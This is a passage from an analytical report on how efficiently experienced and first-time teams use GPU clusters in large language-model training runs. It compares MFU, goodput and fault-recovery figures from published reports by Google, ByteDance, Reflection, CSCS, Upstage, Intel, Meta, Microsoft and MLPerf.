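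*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware interrupted the run several times an hour. Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and continued on the rest at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. At a hypothetical three interruptions per hour of training, ten-minute delays would leave the cluster idle a third of the time, and thirty-second delays about 2%.

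Google reports that the chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. Half of the remaining time went to these reconfigurations and half to rare cases in which the method failed. About 4.5% of the steps the chips did compute were repeats, or rollbacks in which engineers returned to an earlier state to debug the model. If those steps took as long as the others, goodput was about 89%. Most of the repeated work came from engineers' decisions about the model, since Google repeated only 0.25% of steps on suspicion that the hardware had silently miscalculated. Of those repeats, 6% found a real error.

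### ByteDance's recovery method

Wan and colleagues describe each step of ByteDance's system, and a newcomer would have to build or buy something similar. They counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. Of these incidents, 72% produced an explicit error. CUDA errors, which are crashes in the software that runs programs on NVIDIA's GPUs, made up 36% of all incidents, and servers with overloaded CPUs or full main memory caused another 21%. In 11% of incidents, the job hung, slowed down or produced meaningless numbers without a clear cause. The rest were manual restarts.

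The system tries cheap remedies before expensive ones:

1. Monitoring software checks the network, GPUs and servers every few seconds. If it finds a fault it is confident about, it removes the server and restarts the job on a spare.
2. If a job crashes without an obvious culprit, the system runs tests on the GPUs, then on the links within each server, then on the links between servers.
3. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job.
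4. If the job fails again, it undoes the engineers' latest code changes.
5. If that fails as well, it sorts the servers into groups in two different ways and reruns a reduced version of the job on each group. The faulty server is the one that belongs to a failing group both times.

When a job hangs, the software compares what every process was doing at that point and removes the whole group of servers that behaved differently. This sometimes removes eight servers when only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts this because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the diagnosis. It also keeps spare servers ready with the software already loaded, with four spares for a job on 1,024 servers.

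Simple steps resolved most failures. In 19 jobs on 9,600 or more GPUs, removing a server after a live check resolved 33% of failures, a plain restart 23%, and undoing code changes 9%. The more elaborate rerun in groups resolved about 1%. This is encouraging for newcomers, because these simple steps are much easier to copy than the group rerun.

Goodput, the share of productive time, reached up to 97% on the two 9,600-GPU runs. The mixture-of-experts run did somewhat worse than the dense one. It had 125 incidents in one month, compared with 175 in three months for the dense model, and its engineers had written more custom code. Goodput also slipped late in both runs, partly because the team was deploying its long-text training feature for the first time and the new code kept failing. Even ByteDance lost some training time on a first attempt, although its recovery system kept the loss small.

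The 97% may not be directly comparable with Google's 89%. If ByteDance counts repeated steps as productive time, the matching figure for Gemini 2.5 is 93%.

### Has MFU stayed flat?

One argument in debates about AI progress is that skilled teams' MFU has varied by less than a factor of two in six years. The data points start with 30% for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM on a single GPU in 2019 and continue with PaLM, Llama 3 and Llama 4. The highest is 55.2% for ByteDance's MegaScale on 12,288 GPUs, a figure that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) also reports. On this view, better software mostly offsets the growing communication overhead of larger clusters, so MFU stays about the same. If that is right, new teams at least have a fixed target.

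The runs in the table from 2022 onward fit the claim. Their MFU ranges from 38% to 49%, a ratio of 1.3, or about 1.5 with MegaScale included. The earlier years support the claim less well. The 2019 figure comes from a single GPU, which has no other chips to wait for, so it is weak evidence about large runs. The PaLM paper calculated an MFU of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. With GPT-3 included, the range is 2.6-fold, and most of the improvement came before 2022.

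Whether MFU looks flat since PaLM also depends on the choice of peak. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 both trained partly in FP8. Measured against the FP8 peak, their MFU would be about 22% and 20%, and MFU would appear to have fallen by half since PaLM. Smaller differences between runs are also unclear, because switching among the three ways of counting attention changes DeepSeek-V3's MFU by nearly as much as the spread across all the runs in the table.

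Skill can still make a large difference even though finished flagship runs fall within a narrow range. ByteDance's 1.58-fold gain on its mixture-of-experts run, made within a month, exceeds the whole spread between companies since 2022. If that run ended at 45% (ByteDance does not give the absolute figure), it started at 28%. The 608 production jobs that Pedersen and colleagues measured at NVIDIA, an experienced company, averaged 25%, though many of them were small or experimental. The 38–49% range is probably where experienced teams end up after months of tuning, on the runs they tune hardest. A first-time team may start well below it, and the flat trend doesn't show how fast that team would catch up.

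An experienced team on a large run can expect an MFU of roughly 38–49% against the BF16 peak and a goodput of 89–97%. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a delivered share of about 34–48% of peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of aiming for an MFU above 40%, which is within the MFU range above.

A first-time team's figure can be compared with these only if both count operations the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, uses the six-per-parameter shortcut and the BF16 peak, and states that including attention would have added only about 2% to the operation count. Its 21% should therefore be compared with DeepSeek-V3's 35%, which uses the same shortcut. The gap is then a factor of 1.6, instead of the 2.1 that DeepSeek's higher official figure implies.

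### What these reports leave out

Developers choose whether to publish, which run to describe and what period to cover. Meta's 54 days are a "snapshot period" within a longer run. The planned 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training would have taken the full cluster 67 days at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, even without a stop. Meta does not report whether the other weeks went as well. Figures given as "up to 97%" and "up to 47%" also describe the best result. Wan and colleagues were presenting a system they had built, so they had a reason to pick runs where it worked.

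Companies with closed models seldom publish these figures. Google is a partial exception. Its Gemini 2.5 report gives the time lost to faults but no MFU in its account of the training infrastructure. Lablup notes that public operational evidence from production clusters "remains limited". The benchmark therefore relies heavily on figures from developers that release their models openly, and utilization at the leading closed laboratories could be well above or below it.

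The MFU reported for a final run also leaves out the chip time used in earlier tests and abandoned runs. DeepSeek, for example, tested its low-precision training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the final run. A team that abandons a run after 10 days and then completes one in 54 has used 19% more chip time than the completed run alone. First-time teams probably abandon more runs, so comparing only successful runs would understate the effect of inexperience.

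Finally, the benchmark reflects company resources as well as staff skill. Google designs its own chips, and Meta designed the servers and ran its own network and storage for Llama 3. DeepSeek bought its GPUs from NVIDIA but wrote much of its own communication software. None of these reports includes the number of engineers who had trained a model at that scale before, so readers cannot use them to separate the effect of staff experience from that of company resources.

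## What first-time teams report about their own runs

Newcomers publish even less about utilization than experienced developers do, but a few have described a first large run in enough detail for outsiders to check the figures. These teams' prior experience varied widely. Reflection AI, a start-up, had already trained smaller models, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had run scientific software on thousands of chips for years. Several teams also had help from the chip maker's engineers, so these cases show how newcomers perform when they are partly prepared.

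### Reflection AI's Beam

Beam was the first publicly released model from Reflection, an American company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers. Its engineers had trained smaller models, including one with 100 billion parameters, and had learned from earlier runs to expect frequent interruptions. Beam has 501 billion parameters and activates 23.4 billion of them for each token. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips, which combine NVIDIA's B300 GPU with an NVIDIA-designed processor.

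Reflection is the only one of these teams to publish both MFU and goodput for its run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts overall goodput at 77.0%. Multiplied by the average MFU of 18%, which includes the slow periods after restarts, this gives a delivered share of about 14% of peak. The token count provides a check. At six operations per active parameter, training on 23.8 trillion tokens took

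$$23.8 \times 10^{12} \times 6 \times 23.4 \times 10^{9} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Each chip has a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, so in 21.9 days the cluster could have performed

$$6{,}144 \times 2.25 \times 10^{15} \times 21.9 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

By this count the chips delivered 13% of peak, one percentage point less than the published figures imply. The difference probably comes from 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. If the 77% goodput covers only the other 20.2 days, both methods give 14%. Reflection defines goodput as a share of the run's total duration, which suggests that the 77% covers all 21.9 days. But at an MFU of 18%, the cluster would then have processed 25.8 trillion tokens, 2 trillion more than Reflection reports, which is too large a gap to come from rounding.

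Counted the same way, DeepSeek-V3's chips delivered 33% of their peak, 2.4 times the share Beam's chips delivered. Over the whole run, each of Beam's chips averaged 312 trillion useful operations per second and each of DeepSeek's averaged 327 trillion, although Reflection's B300s are newer and have 2.3 times the BF16 peak of DeepSeek's H800s. Part of the gap in utilization comes from number formats, because DeepSeek did some of its arithmetic in FP8 while Reflection trained mostly in BF16.

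Reflection's job recovered from an interruption 103 times. Goodput losses came to about 111 hours, or 65 minutes per recovery. The median standstill was 9.7 minutes, only about a seventh of that average. It took 5.5 minutes to notice the fault, shut the job down and find replacement servers, and 4.2 minutes to restart the training software. Repeated training steps and a minority of much longer stops, such as the power failures that took down every server, must account for most of the rest. Including the slow return to full speed, a typical restart disturbed training for roughly an hour.

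The engineers tuned the alert thresholds, changed how often the job saved checkpoints and improved the detection of faulty hardware before the relaunch that raised goodput from 73.2% to 92.3%. At 92.3% from the start, the run would have taken about 17 days instead of 20, so Reflection spent roughly a sixth of its chip time on learning what to fix. The higher figure covers only 3.4 days, but about 17 faults would have occurred in that time at the run's average rate, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The gain only partly carried over to the next phase, in which Reflection trained Beam on longer texts and goodput was 81.3% in one stage and 86.1% in the other.

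The team also found several causes of low MFU. A small program that rescales numbers between layers kept so much of each chip busy that messages to other chips had to wait. Replacing it shortened every step by 10%. Collecting training statistics from 6,000 GPUs took about 15 seconds each time until the engineers combined the many small messages into a few large ones, which cut this to one second. They also made all the chips pause for Python's memory clean-up at the same moment, because chips that paused at different times delayed one another. This tuning brought steady MFU to 21%.

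Reflection concluded that the frequency of interruptions "depended more on the cluster than on our training stack". Its rate of one interruption per 29,000 GPU-hours supports this, because two other clusters with different owners and software had almost the same rate. The conclusion is still the engineers' judgement, since they published no comparison of the same software on two clusters. If they are right, a newcomer can do little about how often its job stops once it has chosen a provider, and would do better to work on recovery. Reflection did this, and in a later phase of training on about 10,500 GPUs, its system resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help.

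The 14% also excludes spare chips. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the run and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less urgent work until they were needed. Counting all 768 spares would lower the delivered share to about 12%.

### Apertus on a shared supercomputer

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus, a family of open language models, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates the Alps supercomputer. The largest Apertus model is a dense model with 70 billion parameters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. CSCS had deep experience with scientific simulations, but nobody had carried out a complete language-model project on Alps at this scale. The paper's co-authors include staff from NVIDIA and from HPE, which built Alps.

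The production run of the 70-billion-parameter model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 GH200 chips. Early runs on 2,048 GPUs varied widely in speed and restarted often. After the fixes, speed was steady apart from small, regular dips for saving checkpoints and clearing memory. Coles and colleagues show the change in a chart without giving averages, so the size of the gain is unknown. The faults they found lay mostly below the training code:

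| Fault | Effect on training | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' jobs competed for the shared file system | Speed varied from run to run | Moved the training data to solid-state storage |
| The GPU driver moved data between memories automatically | Bursts of interrupts slowed some processor cores | Switched the feature off until a corrected driver arrived |
| The operating system left cached files in GPU memory | Chips ran out of memory unpredictably | Cleared the caches and required 90% of GPU memory to be free before each job |
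| Network software sent control messages in the ordinary traffic class | Exchanges between chips slowed down when the network was busy | Moved the messages to the right class |
| A Linux bug clashed with the GPU driver | Servers crashed during long jobs | Patched the driver to avoid the bug |
| NVIDIA's run-time compiler crashed at random | Large jobs almost never started | Packaged a newer version of the compiler with the job |

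Some of this was bad luck with new hardware. The GH200 lets its processor and GPU share memory, and three of the faults involved software that handled this badly or had not yet been adapted to it. An experienced language-model team would have met the same bugs on Alps, though it might have traced them faster. The Linux bug more clearly reflects a lack of routine testing. Developers had published a fix in 2022, but in 2025 the latest version of the operating system that CSCS had tested for Alps still contained the bug. CSCS was testing its whole software stack under that load for the first time, whereas a company that only trains models does so all the time.

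The team's specialists also sped up training directly. They wrote a custom kernel that ran an unusual component of the model about 20% faster, and they shifted electrical power from the GPUs' memory to their computing cores, where language models need it more. They also merged many small exchanges between chips into fewer large ones.

After this work, the 70-billion-parameter model trained at about 723 tokens per second per GPU. The GPU in the GH200 has the same BF16 peak as the H100, so the MFU was about 31%, counting six operations per parameter per token, and would be slightly higher with attention included. The production run seems to have come close to this speed. The prepared training text took up 63 TB, or nearly 16 trillion tokens at four bytes each, and processing it all at 723 tokens per second per GPU would take about 6 million GPU-hours. Meta's dense Llama 3 reached 38–43% on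 the same generation of GPU, so a first-time team came within a factor of about 1.4 of an experienced one. In a test with the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens, Coles and colleagues scaled from 32 to 4,096 GPUs and kept about 80% of the original speed per GPU.

Fixing a problem for one model did not always fix it for the next. The team's 8-billion-parameter model trained on fewer servers but went through text much faster, and the storage problems came back. In later work on reinforcement learning, two programs on the same server sometimes picked the same network port and crashed the job. With a 0.6% chance per server, nobody is likely to notice this in a small test. On 256 servers the chance that at least one has a collision is

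$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{256} \approx 0.78$$

so about four in five large jobs failed until the engineers corrected the code.

The run took about three months, although 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 chips would take only 61 days. It took longer because CSCS shared the machine with other projects and a storm interrupted its lake-water cooling at one point. Goodput doesn't count this kind of delay when the chips go to other users in the meantime, but a team with a deadline still has to plan for it.

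### Solar Open and its storage fault

Upstage, a South Korean company that had released smaller language models before, developed Solar Open on the 504-GPU cluster in Lablup's study. It used 480 of the GPUs, on 60 servers, and kept three servers in reserve. Upstage ran the cluster with Lablup, the telecoms company SK Telecom, NVIDIA, and VAST Data, which supplied the storage.

The team's first tests on two to four servers went well. On 60 servers, loading the training data took more than eight hours before the first step. According to Lablup, each server's network card showed an unremarkable 4–10 gigabytes per second, and the application's logs showed only a delay. The engineers found the cause when they put everyone's measurements on one timeline. The training program was supposed to read long stretches of data in order, but by the time its requests reached the storage system, they had become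 many small reads at random positions. These overwhelmed the service that tracks where files are.

After Upstage split the data files so that each process read its own part, and changes were made to how VAST Data's system deleted files and read ahead, loading took less than eight minutes. Solar Open's training involved 24 runs over the 55 days that Lablup analysed in detail. If the fault had remained, waiting for data would have taken about 190 hours, compared with 1,294 hours of training. The system was never short of bandwidth, so a team that buys storage by its rated speed would not expect such delays.

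The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives an initial throughput of only 4,000 tokens per second on the B200, compared with 3,200 on the older H200, although the B200's BF16 peak is 2.3 times as high. Some standard software did not yet support the B200, so the engineers needed workarounds and help from the software's developers. Tuning then nearly doubled the B200's throughput. Reflection's low MFU on the closely related B300 may have a similar cause. If so, part of the newcomers' gap comes from using new chips before the software for them is fully tuned.

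Lablup also measured how often automatic restarts succeeded. Its software can retry a failed job after a ten-minute wait, and Lablup grouped successive retries of the same job into chains. The model began training again in 4 of 12 chains (33.3%), while 13 of 104 sessions that people started by hand reached training (12.5%). Lablup acknowledges that chains have an advantage because each includes several attempts. The advantage is large, since the 12 chains contained 61 retries. If each successful chain had one successful retry, under 7% of retries succeeded, a lower rate than for manual starts. One job that failed 30 times in a row lowers the retry rate.

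The figures for lost time are better evidence for automation. When automatic retries worked, the cluster was out of use for a median of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when people restarted the job. The manual cases ranged up to 53 hours because some failures came at night or on weekends. However, there were only four automatic recoveries, and jobs that recover after a simple retry probably had easier faults. Lablup also has an interest in the result, because it sells the software. It reports that the failed chains took up 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of training time, but the percentage is right only if this means 35 hours of the entire cluster, or about 17,000 GPU-hours.

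Most of the retry chains that failed had software or network faults that came back on each attempt. In one case, engineers had replaced a part without renewing the licences for its GPUs, so the job could not assemble 60 servers. It failed for hours, although the retries ran as intended.

Lablup does not report goodput, but it can be roughly estimated from the team's records. Sessions on 60 servers occupied the cluster 96.6% of the time. Each of the 23 abnormal endings lost about an hour of work and another half hour to reloading the model and data, for a total of 2.7% of the training hours. Goodput was therefore 94% at best, and lower if many of the sessions that occupied the cluster never started training. This is a good result for a team that took hours over some recoveries and saved checkpoints a third as often as it should have. As the theory predicts, slow recovery wastes little time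 on 480 GPUs with more than two days between failures.

### Mixture-of-experts training on Aurora

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that has Intel GPUs instead of NVIDIA's. The team works at Intel and knows the chips better than any outside newcomer would. Its experience is useful mainly because few people had trained large language models on this hardware, so the team had to write much of the software that NVIDIA's customers can download.

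They first trained two small models on 3,072 GPU tiles (each Intel GPU has two tiles) for 4 trillion tokens. Then they ran a mixture-of-experts model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 384 to 12,288 tiles. Speed per tile at 12,288 tiles was about 90% of the speed at 384. They increased the batch size along with the number of tiles, which makes the test easier than the one on Alps, so the 90% here is not comparable to the 80% there.

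The 90% figure also does not measure how fast the tiles were to begin with. If a chip computes slowly, data exchange takes up a smaller share of each step, so adding chips lowers efficiency less. Vooturi and colleagues report no MFU or goodput, and they stopped training the larger models after 100 billion tokens because they wanted only to show that the method worked.

Their tuning results are more informative. They started from a public implementation of a mixture-of-experts model, wrote new kernels, and changed how the chips divide the bookkeeping for parameter updates. These changes made training 1.35 to 1.71 times faster, depending on the model. ByteDance's 1.58-fold gain on its own mixture-of-experts run is within this range. So two teams using different chips both found that a naive implementation wasted about a third of the training time.

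Intel found that sending every token to every chip in the group was faster than sending each token only to the few chips that hold its experts, because Intel's communication library handled the regular pattern much better than the irregular one. A team can learn this only by measuring on the actual machine, and a new team has fewer measurements to draw on.

The team also prepared for faults. The software alternates between two checkpoint files, so a crash during saving always leaves one intact. It starts jobs with a few extra servers and swaps one in when a server fails. It checks each chip's results for meaningless numbers before they can spread into the checkpoints. Vooturi and colleagues describe the precautions they thought necessary but do not report how many faults these handled, so it is unclear how well they worked.

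### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta trained OPT-175B in late 2021 on 992 A100 GPUs, a scale that was new to the team. The run took 57 days. The claim that it lost 56% of that time to failures relies on an estimate that it would have taken 25 days under ideal conditions.

Meta's published logbook of the run points to a smaller loss. The logbook's figure for the work is 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 33 days on 1,024 GPUs without faults. On 992 GPUs that is 34 days, so 40% of the 57 days was lost. The 25-day figure matches a lower count of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is six operations per parameter per token for 300 billion tokens. The loss was probably between 40% and 56%. If interruptions continued at the rate of the worst two weeks, each led to between three and a half and five hours of lost time.

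Besides restarting after hardware faults, Meta's engineers restarted the job when the training itself became unstable, going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings. Many of the hardware faults took a long time to fix because the team had too few spare servers. Ordering a replacement from the cloud provider could take hours, and sometimes the provider sent back the same bad machine.

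The logbook's figures also imply an MFU of about 47%, given the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s. While the job was running, Meta therefore used its chips as well as PaLM's developers did, and almost all of its inefficiency came from downtime.

BLOOM had far fewer interruptions than OPT. BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained this 176-billion-parameter model in 2022 on 384 A100s of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Its developers reported one or two GPU failures a week, or one per 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours, while OPT had one interruption per 8,300 GPU-hours. The figures are not strictly comparable, because BLOOM's includes only GPU failures and OPT's includes restarts of every kind.

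BigScience, which trained BLOOM, had spare servers that took over automatically, and it saved a checkpoint every three hours. Its longest stops, of five to ten hours, came from a bug in the data loader and from full disks. BigScience had less money and experience than Meta, but its smaller cluster and spare servers seem to have mattered more. This fits Reflection's view that the cluster determines how often a job stops.

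### Small clusters

A beginner can reach the MFU of a leading laboratory on a single server. Rotaru (2026), at a Romanian nuclear physics institute, trained the five language models of *Neurograf v1* on four H100s with a modified version of nanochat, a public training program. The models range from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, and each processed the same 131 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens per second | MFU |
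|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 664,000 | 12% |
| 560 million | 589,000 | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | 224,000 | 51% |
| 3.2 billion | 105,000 | 52% |
| 6 billion | 45,000 | 42% |

One person using the same code on the same chips got MFUs that differ by a factor of four. The smallest model needs so little arithmetic per step that starting programs and synchronising the chips take most of the time. Rotaru suspects that memory and communication slow down the largest model, but did not measure this. The five runs together used 5,682 GPU-hours and averaged about 45% of peak while training. At one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours, four GPUs would average about ten months between interruptions, so these runs had almost no faults to recover from.

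Low utilization is possible on one server too. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes fitting a sparse mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters onto a single server. It reports that tuning raised the speed of a smaller, 2-billion-parameter version from under 20,000 tokens per second to about 59,000, and that of a 5-billion-parameter version from 12,000 to 37,000. Both sped up about threefold, a much larger gain than ByteDance or Intel achieved at scale. Unusual architectures have no well-tuned public code behind them, unlike Rotaru's standard design.

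The 56% in *Deep Ignorance*, from researchers who were not novices, exceeds Rotaru's best figure by only four points. Experience therefore makes little visible difference to MFU when the model is a standard one and the cluster is small. The delivered share of peak falls mainly in larger jobs:

| Run | Chips | Model type | MFU | Goodput | Delivered share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, all five | 4 H100 | Dense | 45% on average | – | – |
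| Solar Open | 480 B200 | Mixture-of-experts | – | 94% at best (estimate) | – |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100 | Dense | 47% (calculated) | 44–60% | 21–28% |
| Apertus, 70 billion | up to 4,096 GH200 | Dense | 31% (calculated) | – | at most 31% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300 | Mixture-of-experts | 21% steady, 18% average | 77% | 14% |

The run with the lowest delivered share also used the newest chip, used the most chips and trained a mixture-of-experts model, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its shortfall comes from inexperience. The two dense models, OPT and Apertus, are easier to judge. Both had delivered shares below the experienced teams' range of 34–48%, OPT because of its low goodput and Apertus because of its low MFU.

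### Teams that never publish

Every large run in the table produced a finished model. Developers usually give utilization figures in the technical report that accompanies a release, and a team that gives up after two months has nothing to release. Readers know about the weeks of poor goodput at Meta and Reflection only because both runs finished. Companies also have little reason to tell investors or customers that they wasted a few million GPU-hours.

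The newcomers that publish had unusual advantages. NVIDIA and HPE engineers worked on Apertus, and NVIDIA and VAST Data helped run Solar Open's cluster. Intel trained on its own chips. Reflection could afford more than 6,000 of the newest GPUs for three weeks. A company that rents a cluster from a small provider and has no contacts at NVIDIA would probably take longer to trace a fault in a driver or network library, and may never trace it.

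There is some bias in the opposite direction, which could make a published first attempt look rougher than an average successful one. Newcomers whose first run went smoothly have less to write about, and Coles and colleagues were writing for other supercomputing centres, which want to hear about faults.

Accounts of troubled runs that succeeded do not make up for the missing accounts of failed runs. An abandoned run's delivered share of peak is zero, because none of its computation ends up in a model. Missing MFU figures are probably not random either. Lablup and Coles et al. both describe their work at length without stating an MFU, and a team with a good one would have good reason to mention it.

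## Comparisons on the same hardware

The experienced developers and newcomers described so far trained different models on different chips, and either difference could explain the gap in their utilization. A cleaner comparison keeps the hardware fixed and changes only the software or the people who run it. ByteDance and Microsoft have each published such a comparison for a cluster of thousands of chips, and the public benchmark MLPerf collects results from many companies on the same models and chips.

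### ByteDance's software against the public version

In *MegaScale*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public training library, with MegaScale, a system ByteDance's engineers built on top of it. Both ran on ByteDance's cluster of NVIDIA Ampere chips, the generation of the A100, and trained a dense model with 175 billion parameters using the same batch size.

| GPUs | Batch (texts per step) | Megatron-LM's MFU | MegaScale's MFU | Ratio |
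|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 53.0% | 65.3% | 1.23 |
| 1,024 | 768 | 44.7% | 59.0% | 1.32 |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 1.21 |
| 12,288 | 6,144 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 1.34 |

At the largest size, Megatron-LM, the public software, would need 2.37 days to train on 300 billion tokens, and MegaScale would need 1.75 days. MegaScale's lead grew with the cluster when the batch size stayed fixed, so each chip had less work. In a second test, on a model with 530 billion parameters, the engineers enlarged the batch along with the cluster. Megatron-LM then lost only 1.6 points of MFU as the cluster grew, and MegaScale led by at most 6.1 points. Good communication software therefore seems to matter most to teams that cannot enlarge the batch, including teams near a compute ceiling if a larger batch would waste operations.

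Jiang and colleagues also added their changes one at a time, on 256 GPUs, starting from an MFU of 47.7%:

| Change | Gain in MFU | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute two parts of each layer at the same time instead of in sequence | 4.6 points | The model |
| Let each token look only at nearby tokens | 1.0 points | The model |
| Exchange data while the chips compute | 6.2 points | Software |
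| Faster kernels | 1.7 points | Software |
| Better data loading and other fixes | 1.1 points | Software |
| Triple the batch, with a different rule for updating parameters | 3.0 points | The training method |

The total gain is 17.6 points, but nearly half of it comes from changes to the model or the training method. The software changes alone add 9 points, which would make training about 1.19 times as fast. ByteDance's engineers tested the model and training-method changes on a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, and found that they did not harm learning. A developer with a different model might not want these changes, or might find that they somewhat reduce quality per operation.

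ByteDance's engineers seem to have tuned Megatron-LM reasonably well, though people who build a system have little reason to tune its rival. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, who developed the library, reached 52% of peak on 3,072 GPUs with a trillion-parameter model (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021). ByteDance's engineers reached 48.7% with it on the same number of GPUs, using a much smaller model that gives each chip less work per exchange.

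ByteDance's engineers ran both systems, which is a bigger problem for the question of experience. They had already removed faulty servers and designed the network, and in the 256-GPU test they left their network tuning on for Megatron-LM too. A first-time team that downloads Megatron-LM gets none of this, so 41% is closer to what an expert gets from public tools than to what a beginner would get. The factor of 1.34 measures the gain from ByteDance's private code.

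Even on one cluster, identical settings gave different speeds from run to run. The engineers traced this to slower machines, about 0.5% of the total, which the scheduler sometimes included in a job. A comparison of two teams based on one run each could therefore reflect which machines each team happened to get. MFU also fell gradually during long runs, partly because of the same uncoordinated pauses for Python's memory clean-up that slowed Beam.

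A ByteDance production run on more than 10,000 GPUs restarted over 100 times in several weeks. Finding and diagnosing a fault took under 10 minutes on average, and the job caught up with its earlier progress within 15 minutes. ByteDance's engineers put effective training time above 90%, but they did not run Megatron-LM for weeks to compare its downtime.

### Microsoft on an unfamiliar chip

*SIGMA* (2025), a report by a team at Microsoft Research, describes an experienced company's training on chips that were new to the market. The cluster had up to 2,144 of these chips, which the team does not name. Between March and July 2025, the hardware stayed largely the same while the team built software to manage it.

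The team's measure of effective utilization rose 7.9-fold, from 11.96% in March to 94.45% in July. It is the share of the cluster's total chip time that jobs kept busy, which differs from both MFU and goodput. The monthly figures suggest that most of the rise came from running more jobs on the cluster. In March, jobs seem to have held only 13.3% of the chip time, although 86.3% was available. By July they held 94.5%. Within the time that jobs held, chips were busy about 90% of the time in March and 99.9% in July. Filling the cluster with jobs therefore contributed a factor of 7.1, and reducing idle time within jobs a factor of 1.1. Effective utilization had already reached 85.26% in April, so the March figure may be low largely because the cluster had just opened. The 7.9-fold rise should not be read as a measure of how badly an unprepared team trains.

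The recovery figures are more useful. In March, operators restarted every failed job by hand, and recovery took 2.52 hours on average. Automatic detection and restarts began in April, and the average fell to 0.37 hours that month and 0.16 hours, or just under 10 minutes, in July. Slow recovery took up a lot of potential training time because early failures were so frequent. In the first phase, half of all jobs on more than 1,440 chips failed within 2.67 hours. That is roughly one failure per 4,000 to 5,500 chip-hours, compared with one interruption per 29,000 for Beam. With a failure every 2.67 hours, the recovery formula predicts that a cluster would train about 51% of the time at March's average recovery time and 94% at July's.

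The time to return a faulty server to service also fell, from 116 hours to 12. The average time to detect a disruption dropped from 27 hours in March to about one in July. The team connected its monitoring to the repair system of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, so that a diagnosed hardware fault automatically opened a repair ticket. A newcomer renting from another company would have to persuade its provider to build such a link.

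There was no control group, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the software. New hardware usually fails less after its first months, as operators remove weak parts and the manufacturer corrects its drivers. Average recovery time also doubled between April and May before falling again. Still, recovery depends mostly on procedures, and a sevenfold gain in the month when automation began is hard to attribute to better chips.

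Some of the losses came from the model. The team lists three failures in which training went wrong, with the time it took to find the cause:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training time wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical bug in the attention kernel | 4 days | 0.03 days |
| Badly chosen activation ratio and weight decay | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Bad initial values for the parameters | 14 days | 15 days |

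The third wasted by far the most time. Training looked healthy for tens of thousands of steps before the model collapsed, and smaller test models did not show the problem. The 15 wasted days equal a fifth of the 75-day run that followed. The initial values at fault were probably the defaults in Megatron-LM. In the team's tests on a small model, those defaults produced the same warning pattern as the collapse, and the simpler method that DeepSeek uses did not. A team that had trained a large mixture-of-experts model before might have known to change them. Microsoft's engineers now watch how the size of the parameters varies from layer to layer. During the 75-day run, they used this to detect a developing problem at step 6,000, a fifth of the number of steps the earlier run took to collapse.

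MFU rose from 9.86% to 21.08% over 12 weeks on 2,048 chips. The model was a mixture-of-experts design with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. As with MegaScale, part of the gain came from changing the training job. Raising the batch from 16 million tokens to 37 million added 3.2 points. Another 5 came mostly from dividing the model more evenly. The engineers had split 64 layers into eight groups of eight, each on its own chips, but the last group also had to produce the model's output, so the other seven kept waiting for it. Moving one layer from the last group to the first helped, but the first group then had nine layers and became the slowest. The engineers finally removed a layer from the model. Faster kernels, which specialists usually write, added less than a point where the team lists them separately.

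The team's 21% cannot be compared with Beam's 21%, because the team gives neither the chip's peak performance nor the number format. Still, it shows that when the chip and its software are unfamiliar, even an experienced company can start at half the MFU it later reaches.

### Many operators on one chip

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, in which each entrant trains a standard model to a set quality and submits the time taken. MLCommons (2026) published the version 6.0 results in June, with entries from 24 organisations. Several trained the same language model on one rack of 72 GB300 chips, the chip Reflection used for Beam.

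| Test on 72 GB300 chips | Published times, in minutes | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense, 8 billion parameters) | Lambda 11.59, NVIDIA 11.75, HPE 11.82, GigaComputing 11.84, Nebius 11.87 | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (mixture-of-experts, 21 billion parameters) | Fastest 18.05, Nebius 18.20, Lambda 18.35 | 1.7% |

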